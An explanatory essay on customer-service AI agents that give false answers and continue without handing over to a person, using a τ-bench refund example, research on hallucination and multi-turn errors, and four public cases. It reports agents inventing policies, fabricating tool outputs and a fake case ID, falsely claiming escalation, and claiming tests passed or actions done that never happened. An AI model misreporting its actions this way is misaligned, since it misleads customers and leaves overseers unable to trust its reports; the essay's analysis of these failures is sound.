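# When a customer-service AI agent gets it wrong and carries on: finding the point where a person is needed

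## What a customer-service agent does and how it comes to say false things

A customer-service agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible text) that a company has connected to its customer chat and its own software. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) lists four parts of the job: communicating with users, retrieving information, following business rules and executing actions that change the company's records. The last part makes mistakes more serious, because an agent can cancel a customer's booking or send her refund to the wrong account, while a chatbot without tools can only misinform her.

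### One refund, step by step

Few companies publish the inner workings of their agents, but *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public test for agents, includes the full policy text, tools and records of an invented online shop. Its 2024 scores are out of date, though researchers still test new models on its successors. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants, among other things, to return a steel water bottle that cost $54.04.

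The model receives Mei's message along with the system prompt, a text she never sees that contains the shop's policy, and a description of each tool. At every turn it produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model has no other access to the shop, including its order database. Mei sees neither the calls nor their results.

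The policy requires the agent to identify her first, by email address or by name and zip code. A lookup then returns her order, with items, prices, payment and status, and the agent may proceed only if the status is "delivered". The model receives what the record contains at that moment, and the record may show "delivered" even if the bottle never reached her door.

In this shop the whole policy fits into the prompt. A company with thousands of help pages usually adds a document search, which finds passages related to the customer's question and pastes them into the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The input lacks any relevant passages that the search missed, and often has no sign that a page is out of date.

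Next the agent must list the details of the return and wait for an explicit "yes" before it calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and a payment method for the refund. The software rejects some bad calls, such as one naming a payment method missing from Mei's profile. Other rules are written in the policy but not enforced by the software. In the airline version of the test, the tool that cancels a reservation does not check whether the rules allow the cancellation, so the agent must check. If the model misreads the rules and cancels a reservation when it shouldn't, the cancellation still goes through.

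After a successful call, the order changes to "return requested" and the shop emails Mei instructions for sending the bottle back. The model then writes its reply. The order record shows a requested return but not yet a completed refund, so "your refund has been processed" would be false even though the call succeeded. This design has no step that compares the reply with the tool result before Mei reads it.

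One more tool transfers the customer to a person. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces an airline prompt in which this tool is the last of fourteen. A person joins the conversation only if the model calls it. The shop's policy reserves transfers for requests that the agent's own actions cannot handle. For an agent that has the right tool but unreliable information, the policy contains no instruction to transfer, only a general instruction not to make anything up.

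### Why a model guesses

Models still make things up, which is usually called hallucination. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) defines it as false information that a language model outputs. For a support desk, it is more useful to define hallucination as output that is stated as fact but supported by neither the company's records nor the conversation. This includes a lucky guess about Mei's delivery date, because the next guess may be wrong. If the agent accurately quotes false information from an outdated help page, that is not a hallucination, and the company should fix the page.

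Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the guessing in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Suppose that this text contains no errors at all. The model will still produce some, because generating only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. To make this exact, the paper turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random plausible errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong, the share of errors in the model's own output obeys

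err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at that cut-off. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will state false ones. According to the paper, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

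Mei's order presumably appears there zero times. Without a successful lookup, the model has only the general pattern of what order statuses look like.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests pull the other way, since most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so guessing pays however small *p* is. Of ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Its proposed repair is to announce a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer becomes

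p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then loses 0.6 points on average, and abstaining is better.

The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), added measurements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four frontier models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and told them how the scoring worked. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but still far too rarely. At settings equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have beaten them. This suggests that adding "answer only if you are sure" to the prompt is unlikely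 to solve the problem.

The result applies only partly to customer service, because these were trivia questions and an agent with the order record in its input has an easier task. The experiment also measures overconfidence without showing where it comes from. To show the role of scoring, the paper compares two OpenAI models on the same questions. o4-mini got more than three quarters of them wrong but scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would pick the worse model for a help desk. The claim that developers do choose this way rests on an argument about incentives, and how much of the guessing it explains is unsettled.

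Other explanations may compete with this one or add to it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the human raters whose preferences steer later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model is rewarded for sounding sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical result from 2024 that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. These last two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's does not require the model to answer every question. A support agent can leave some questions unanswered because it can refer the customer elsewhere.

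Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that grounding answers in documents has made them more accurate, but not 100% accurate. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a document search doesn't produce a confident answer.

### Four kinds of error

A refund conversation can go wrong in four ways, which differ in how easily the company can repair the error and whether Mei could notice it.

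| Kind of error | Example | Can the company undo it? | Can the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of policy | "You can return anything within a year", when no such rule exists | Yes, until she relies on it | Only if she checks the published terms |
| False statement about her account | "Your order is still on its way", when the record shows it as delivered | Yes, with a fresh lookup, if nothing has followed from it | Often, when it concerns something she can see for herself |
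| False action report | "I have submitted your return", when the log shows no return | Usually, by doing it late, unless a deadline has passed | Not at the time; later, when no email or money arrives |
| Wrong action really carried out | The agent returns the wrong item from her order | Depends on the tools and on how far the money or goods have moved | Usually afterwards, though she may not complain if the error favours her |

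The account of guessing above explains the first two well, since they are false statements of fact. It explains false action reports less well, because the model does not need to recall the answer from its training text. The tool result, or the absence of one, is in its input. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent telling a user that an order has been submitted when it is still a draft. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a worse case, from a test in which the model GLM 5.3 FlashX was asked to arrange an Amazon return. When it ran into authentication and API errors, the model invented tool outputs and return identifiers and claimed success.

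*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) has the largest count of false claims of success in simulated customer service. It covers 9,876 runs by eight model families on a successor of τ-bench and counts the failed runs whose last message claimed a completed action. These made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, or roughly one in ten of all runs there. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks that it had.

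These figures are probably too high as an estimate of false action reports alone. Advani's label combines a confident closing message with a wrong final database, so it can also include an agent that took a wrong action and accurately reported it. *J-tau* (2026) notes that τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct result, so some of the failures may not be the agent's fault. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, separates the cases more finely. Of the false claims it analysed, fourteen had no supporting tool evidence, four contradicted a tool result, and nine were premature or misstated the existing state.

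There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of agent failures and found 679 reports, 10.3% of the total, in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. The reports cover all kinds of agents, and people who write up a failure are not a random sample. Developers seem to take the problem seriously, since recent safety documents from Anthropic and OpenAI cover false claims of completion or success, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

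In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has her own tools and can check the state of her phone, Advani found that only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. Advani warns that a single domain with 15 such cases cannot prove that the checking made the difference. In the refund example, Mei has no such check, only a polite message that she has reason to believe.

Wrong actions are the hardest errors to repair, and the agent often cannot repair them itself. The shop in τ-bench gives its agent seven tools that change records, but none can withdraw a return. In one recorded run, a customer wanted to exchange two items from the same order. The agent, running on GPT-4o, exchanged one item first and then could not exchange the other, because the shop allows only one exchange per order. False statements can also lead to wrong actions. In a travel-booking task in *An Evaluation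 of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared in its tool output, then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never observed.

### Where a person should have come in

Suppose Mei has removed her credit card from her profile and has no gift card. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. She says "yes", the agent calls the return tool, and the tool returns an error because it cannot find the payment method. The agent now has no permitted way to refund her.

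This turn is the handover point, the earliest turn at which a person should have taken over, given what could be known then. Escalation is the decision to pass the conversation, or one action within it, to a person. For example, an employee might approve a different refund method while the agent keeps talking to Mei. Handover is the transfer itself, including what the company tells the employee and what it tells Mei. If the agent instead writes that her refund is on its way, everything it says and does from that message on with no person involved is unsupervised continuation. Here, that means the false report, the promise of money within a week and the friendly goodbye.

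In that definition, "could be known" includes facts the agent could have looked up but didn't. Checking Mei's profile would have revealed the missing card before she said "yes", so a strict auditor would put the handover point a turn or two earlier. The phrase does not include what is clear only in hindsight. If the agent repeats a return period from an outdated help page and nothing in the conversation contradicts it, the handover point comes only when Mei quotes the different period on the shop's website. The handover point can also come before any error, for instance if Mei's first message says that the bottle shattered and cut her hand.

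An agent can even misreport the handover by writing that a colleague will take over when the log shows no transfer. Advani's count would mostly miss this, because it sorts failed runs by their closing words and classes "transferring you to a human agent" as an honest admission of failure.

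## Four cases in which no person stepped in

Mei Davis is a fictional customer in a test, but four real customers ran into similar trouble between November 2022 and July 2026, and their cases became public. The companies' logs are not public, so deciding where a person should have taken over requires some judgement, based on what the customers, several journalists and one tribunal put on record.

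### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline ruled out requests made after the trip. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

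Moffatt booked the outward flight that day for $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) and the return flight five days later for $845.38. Also on 11 November, Moffatt phoned Air Canada to ask how big the discount would be, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380. So a person was involved on the day of the chatbot's mistake. But the tribunal had no evidence that the call covered applying for the discount after the trip, and the employee probably did not know what the chatbot had written.

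Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and was still emailing the airline on 5 February 2023, when Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference.

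On a strict reading, the handover point was the chatbot's first answer, because two of the airline's texts contradicted each other on a question worth several hundred dollars to the customer, and only an employee could decide which one was the policy. A more lenient reading requires some sign of trouble in the conversation, and there probably was none, since Moffatt had no reason to question a welcome answer. The strict reading is more useful to a company because it can compare its chatbot's answers with its web pages before any customer asks. On either reading, the employee who wrote to Moffatt in February knew about both texts, but the dispute went on for another year.

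The tribunal decided the case on 14 February 2024 as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things: that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. On negligence, Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

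Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of the website and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether from a static page or a chatbot. Two legal commentaries, McMillan's *A Word of Caution* and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, attribute the separate-entity argument to the airline, but in the decision it is how Rivers interpreted an argument that the airline did not explain.

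The tribunal awarded $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Rivers made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour. The publicity probably did Air Canada more harm than the payment. The law firm McMillan advises companies in this position to consider settling out of court.

Moffatt was probably not dealing with a language model, although many people know the case as an AI hallucination and Deborah Yao uses the word in her headline, *Air Canada Held Responsible for Chatbot’s Hallucinations*. The case is therefore poor evidence about hallucination, though it is good evidence about liability and contradictory company texts. Nothing in the decision supports the hallucination label. Rivers noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he used a general definition that would also fit a program with scripted answers.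 McMillan suggests that the mistake may have come from an inaccurate or outdated script. According to National Magazine, an Air Canada spokesperson said the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal never tested that statement, but the timing fits, because Moffatt's chat took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yao dates the start of Air Canada's chatbot to "last summer", which in an article about a 2024 ruling would be well after the chat, so she may be describing a later system.

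It is uncertain how far the holding reaches. Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision contains so little explanation of why Air Canada was negligent. The airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. That defence might work for a company that had tested its agent carefully. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, prefers the doctrine of apparent authority, under which liability depends on what the business led a reasonable customer to believe its agent could do. Careful testing would then be no excuse, but the customer's reliance would still have to be reasonable. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and believed the answer. Hinojosa describes a harder case, in which a customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount, after which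 the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

### Cursor's support agent "Sam"

Cursor is an AI code editor made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025 some customers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them, who posted on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven, emailed support and quickly received a reply from "Sam". According to CCStartup (2025), which reposted an Ars Technica article, Sam described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", and the customer did not suspect that Sam was a program.

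Cursor had no such policy; the agent had invented it in reply to a bug report. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, traces the logouts to a race condition, a software fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

Other users then took the Reddit post as confirmation of a real policy change, and several announced that they were cancelling. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative posted a correction on Reddit three hours later. eWeek identifies him as Michael Truell, a co-founder. Truell later apologised. The company, which used AI as a first filter for incoming support emails, refunded the customer and began to label AI-written replies.

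The handover point was again the first reply. The customer had described a problem and needed to know whether the behaviour was intended. The agent couldn't have had a document saying it was, because Cursor had no such rule. It could have said that it didn't know, or passed the email to someone who could investigate. In a log, the exchange would have looked like a success because the customer got a prompt answer and no employee had to help. It would also have raised the containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved.

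According to The Register, more than one customer received such a reply. If so, the company had another chance to notice the problem. One email about logouts could be a misunderstanding, but several in a short time suggest a bug. An employee reading the incoming mail might have seen the pattern. An agent that handles each email separately would not, unless the company had built something to count emails about the same problem.

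Nobody has published the number of cancellations, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists them only as reported. Goldman's (2025) *A customer support AI went rogue* reports that the company had reached $100 million in annual revenue, so the lost subscriptions may have mattered little to it. The embarrassment was more visible. Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, blamed Cursor's leaders for not telling customers that Sam was a bot. The new labels address her complaint and may prompt a customer to doubt an answer or ask for a person, but they don't stop the agent from inventing another policy.

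### Who Gives A Crap's 24 rolls

Who Gives A Crap is an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription. In 2026 its co-founder Simon Griffiths emailed subscribers that prices would rise "by a few dollars". One customer's notice listed a bamboo paper subscription as going from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48. The real increase was from $1.38 to about $1.45 a roll, but the customer had reason to think the price was rising to $2.90.

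The customer replied to the email to question the increase. An AI agent answered in the name of the "Customer Happiness Team", confirmed that the plan "will indeed be changing" to half as many rolls at the higher price, and apologised for "unclear messaging". The Australian business site SmartCompany first reported the story. The details here come from two later accounts, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) and CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*.

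CXM connects the incident with hallucination, but the label doesn't quite fit because the agent did not make up the 24 rolls. They were in the company email to which the customer was replying, so the conversation supported the agent's answer even though it was false. Comparing the answer with that email would not have revealed the error. Comparing it with the company's price list presumably would have, but the company has not said whether the agent could see that list.

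The agent should have handed over to a person when the customer asked the question, unless it could look up the correct price itself. The customer was disputing a price that conflicted with the co-founder's announcement of a few dollars. CXM sensibly recommends that an agent check the source system again when a fact is disputed, and pass the conversation to a person if it can't. CXM also recommends testing what an agent does when a customer objects to something it has just said. That test is worth running, but it would have missed this failure because the agent's only reply in the published exchange was already wrong.

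The company had already thought about where to use AI. Its director of customer experience operations, Jordan Cousins, discussed this in an interview summarised two months earlier in Chattermill's *How To Love A Customer Podcast*. His test was whether a situation needs a person to read it and consider doing something differently. Address changes, for example, could go to AI. His team had once built a chat widget, but almost nobody used it because customers were used to replying to emails, so the team put its new AI-assisted system in the email queue. If the agent in the July story was part of that system, a customer's reply to a price notice would have gone to that queue. Cousins' test is reasonable, but it depends on recognising when a person is needed, and "Is this price right?" looks like a simple request until someone compares the two roll counts.

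A spokesperson told SmartCompany that the company had "immediately shut down" the agent and emailed the customer a correction. The company says it has identified and corrected the root cause, but the cause is not public, and neither is how long the customer believed the false price. Neither account mentions a financial loss, but the company lost the use of its agent, at least for a time. According to Mitchell, it is still evaluating what role AI should play in its customer support.

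### Meta's case number

Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, was having trouble getting Facebook to pay him and needed to change the name of his page to his legal name. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that he exchanged dozens of messages with an AI agent over several days without resolving the problem, while he pressed for a call or an email from a person. He finally asked whether the agent was really escalating his problem or only saying so. It replied "I'm actually escalating it", promised that a human agent would respond soon and gave him a case number.

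Fisk Bennett was suspicious and asked the agent whether it had intentionally misled him by claiming to have created a ticket. The agent answered, "Yeah, kinda," and added, "I generated a fake Case ID to play along and provide a response." It then offered to try creating a real support request. Mitchell dates the exchange to April 2026.

This answer came from the same system that had just produced the case number and deserves no more trust, though news reports treat it as a confession. Fisk Bennett's question already contained an explanation, including a motive, and the agent agreed with it as readily as it had agreed when he asked whether it was escalating. Only Meta's ticket log could show whether a ticket existed. KIRO 7 mentions no reply to the case number from a person, which could mean that there was no ticket or that nobody opened it.

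Why the agent behaved this way is even less certain. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that chatbots are built to satisfy people, so a fake ticket number that satisfies someone counts as a valid solution. Mitchell writes that the agent could not escalate and that its only objective was to keep the customer away from human staff. Jaques's general explanation is plausible, but Mitchell's claim would need evidence from inside Meta, and he gives none.

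It is also unclear whether Fisk Bennett was using an official support channel. KIRO 7 calls the system "Facebook's AI customer service agent, Llama", but Llama is the name of Meta's family of language models. Mitchell calls it Meta AI, which is the name of the company's general chatbot and part of the name of its official Meta AI support assistant. The support assistant existed at the time. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced it in December 2025, and iPhone in Canada's *Facebook, Instagram Get Faster AI Support* (2026) reported its global launch on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) lists profile settings among the things it helps with, and Meta's *Customer support* page says it can take action for users directly.

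The two possibilities call for different fixes. If Fisk Bennett was using the general chatbot, it may have had no ticket tool, and Meta should have made it tell him so and direct him to the real support channel. If he was using the official assistant, a service Meta advertises as able to act for its users probably produced a false action report about the escalation itself. Meta has not said which one he was using. KIRO 7 asked it for comment three times over ten days and had no reply by its deadline.

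The agent should have handed the case to a person by the time he first asked for one, or earlier if it had no way to change the page name. Instead, it carried on for days without supervision. The case number was the most harmful part, since a customer who thinks a person is on the way may stop looking for one. The name change went through about a month after his trouble began, while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. He credits the news coverage, though nobody has confirmed the connection. By then he had also filed a complaint with the state's attorney general. KIRO 7 gives no figure for the income he missed.

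### How often this happens

Four publicised cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate. That requires the total number of conversations and the number of failures, including those nobody noticed. The coverage gives neither number for any of the four companies.

The cases are also an unusual selection. Each became public because a customer doubted or challenged what a company had told them, kept the evidence and found somewhere to take it. Moffatt pursued a claim for over a year, and Fisk Bennett has a YouTube channel with more than 100,000 subscribers. A customer who believed the doubled price was real and cancelled, or who was refunded too much and kept the money, would not appear in any news story.

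Mitchell writes that more and more companies are paying for such blunders. That may be true, but the growing number of news stories could also come from wider use of agents or from journalists learning to look for blunders. His list also mixes different problems. It includes a case in which a Chipotle agent answered coding questions and one in which Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, talked about its mother. The University of Sydney (2026) traces Olive's remarks to old scripted lines so, as with Air Canada, a strange answer does not prove that a language model wrote it.

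Surveys don't fill the gap. A survey of 20,000 people by the data firm Qualtrics, cited by KIRO 7, found that nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. Meta reports that most people who gave feedback on its support assistant had a positive experience. Both figures measure how customers felt, and Moffatt would presumably have given the chatbot a good rating on 11 November, before he learned that its answer was wrong.

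At Air Canada, Cursor and Who Gives A Crap, a person should have stopped the first known answer, so a monitor that waited for the customer to become frustrated would have acted too late. In the Meta case, the same monitor would have had days to act.

| | Air Canada | Cursor | Who Gives A Crap | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | November 2022; ruling in February 2024 | April 2025 | Reported in July 2026 | April 2026 |
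| What the customer asked | How to get a bereavement fare | Why a second login ended the first session | Whether a price increase was right | To change a page name, then to reach a person |
| What the system answered | Apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling | Cursor allows one device per subscription | Yes, $69.50 for 24 rolls | A person will reply, and here is a case number |
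| Handover point | The first answer, on a strict reading | The first reply | The customer's question, unless the agent could check the price | The first request for a person, or earlier |
| When a person came in | By phone the same day, without correcting the error; an employee admitted it in February 2023 | About three hours after the Reddit post | After someone flagged the error; date not public | About a month after the trouble began, apparently |
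| Known cost | $812.02 and worldwide publicity | A refund, an unknown number of cancellations and a public apology | The agent taken offline | A month's delay and a complaint to the attorney general |
| Was it a language model? | Probably not | Yes | An AI agent, of unpublished design | Yes, but which Meta product is unclear |

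## Why an agent carries on after a mistake

Meta's agent carried on for days without passing Fisk Bennett to a person. Several mechanisms in the language model and the software around it can keep an agent going like this, and a company's own targets can make all of them worse.

### The model builds on its own earlier text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier replies. If the agent has told Mei Davis that her bottle is still in transit, that sentence stays in its input at every later turn, alongside the policy and the tool results, and makes later replies more likely to agree with it.

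In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with GPT-4 and the model then behind ChatGPT. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked each model about its own false claims in a new session, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%. So the models had often justified a wrong first answer with claims they could identify as false when asked about them separately.

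The researchers chose these questions to trigger the effect, so the error rates don't apply to a help desk. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors. But in about 95% of the questions GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim.

Long conversations might also go wrong because of their length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn the model had to add one word's number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors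 the models made at turn 100. Using a larger model reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. That works for sums, but a support agent can't ignore what it has told the customer. If it has promised Mei a refund, a good reply has to deal with the promise. Deleting old turns also helped in the experiment, because each sum needed only the latest total. In a refund conversation, deleting them would remove the identity check, the order lookup and Mei's "yes".

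The newest measurement, in Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), comes from long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the model with eight billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. This isn't a reason for a company to avoid larger models, despite the paper's title, because the share of claims that were unsupported after a supported one fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. Multiplying 29% by 1.71 gives about 50%, so after an unsupported claim, roughly half of the larger model's next claims were also unsupported. The paper is a single-author preprint on fairly small open models. Part of the clustering may also reflect topics on which a model is weak, although Chakrabarti tried to limit this by using only answers that contained both kinds of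 claim.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Customers rarely say everything at once. Mei might write that she wants to return something, then say it's a bottle, and only later mention that she has cancelled her credit card.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction in one message. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. One of the six tasks was writing tool calls, which is close to what a support agent does. On that task, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3.

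Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (its 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs became 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of what the next customer with the same problem will get. The gap was still about 30 points when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice.

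The models tended to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer when the missing facts arrived. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies contained more assumptions.

The experiment was harder for the models than customer service in one way and easier in another. Nobody told them to ask questions, whereas the policy in τ-bench makes the agent identify the customer and wait for a "yes" before it changes anything. But the scoring was lenient, because a conversation counted as a success once the model gave a right answer, even if it had first given several wrong ones that Mei might have acted on.

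Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss of accuracy, compared with 39% for older models, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran a version closer to a help desk, in which the system searches documents before each reply. Across ten models and seven search methods, answer quality fell by 11.7%, and the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model in the test, lost 5.4 points out of 100. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, but its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

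Part of this loss came from the search, because a question split into fragments makes a poor query. With four of the seven search methods, rewording the question accounted for the entire average loss, and searching again at each turn recovered some of it. The model also contributed to the loss. Even when the system had found every necessary passage both for the whole question and for the fragments, answers in the piecemeal conversations scored 11.6 points lower. A company that investigates a wrong answer should look at what the agent searched for as well as what it did with the results.

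There is less evidence on agents with tools. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. According to the paper, this drop doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, partly because the automated judge had no access to tool results from earlier requests.

Restating the facts helps somewhat. Laban and colleagues found that when the simulated user repeated all earlier details at every turn, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3 points, compared with 93.0 when it received everything in a single message. In the document-search version, repetition closed the gap entirely for some search methods. This gives a company another reason, besides getting the customer's consent, to have its agent list the details before it acts.

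### What the customer claims

An agent might also carry on because it accepts something false from the customer. Meta's agent agreed with Fisk Bennett's explanation of its motives, and the Who Gives A Crap agent confirmed a typo that the customer had questioned. But in two experiments on actions, a customer's claim often made agents more careful.

In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers withheld a record that an agent needed to check before acting. DeepSeek acted anyway in 23 of 43 cases, GLM in 20 of 43 and Qwen in 23 of 43. When the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the models acted in only 6, 10 and 6 cases. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found the same pattern in 27 agents. In its tasks, a user falsely claimed that a record was empty when something else still depended on it. The agents acted in under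 a third of runs with the claim and about two thirds without it. The claim also roughly tripled the share of runs in which the agent opened the dependent records.

A likely explanation is that a claim gives the agent something specific to check. If so, a request that doesn't mention the relevant condition may be riskier than one that misstates it. Mei's "please return my bottle" gives the agent less reason to check the delivery status than "please return my bottle, it arrived yesterday".

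False claims can still cause harm despite these results. The three models in the first experiment acted on the unsupported assurance in 14% to 23% of cases. Both experiments also measured what the models did, whereas the public failures were in what agents said. And some claims have no record to check them against. If Mei writes that an employee promised her a refund by phone, the agent may have no tool to confirm or refute it.

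### Reports of actions that never happened

As in the refund example, a typical agent has no step that checks its reply against the log, so Mei can read "I have submitted your return" when the agent never made the call to submit it. False claims of success were common in Advani's simulations.

An agent can make false claims about what it has done even when it can check the record. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents trading with one another in a simulated market. Of their false claims, 84.5% concerned past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about deliveries. The agents had a ledger tool that could have settled all 137 payment claims, and in 73% of those cases the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. No tool could settle the delivery claims. Since false claims appeared both with and without a means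 of checking, the results suggest that giving an agent access to the log is not enough. Something has to compare the log with the reply before the customer reads it.

Coding agents make similar reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' summaries with their session logs. One agent took twelve actions, none of which ran a test, and then reported that all tests passed. These agents had no customer, so a wish to please the customer can't be the whole explanation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* likewise put no pressure on its agents to lie.

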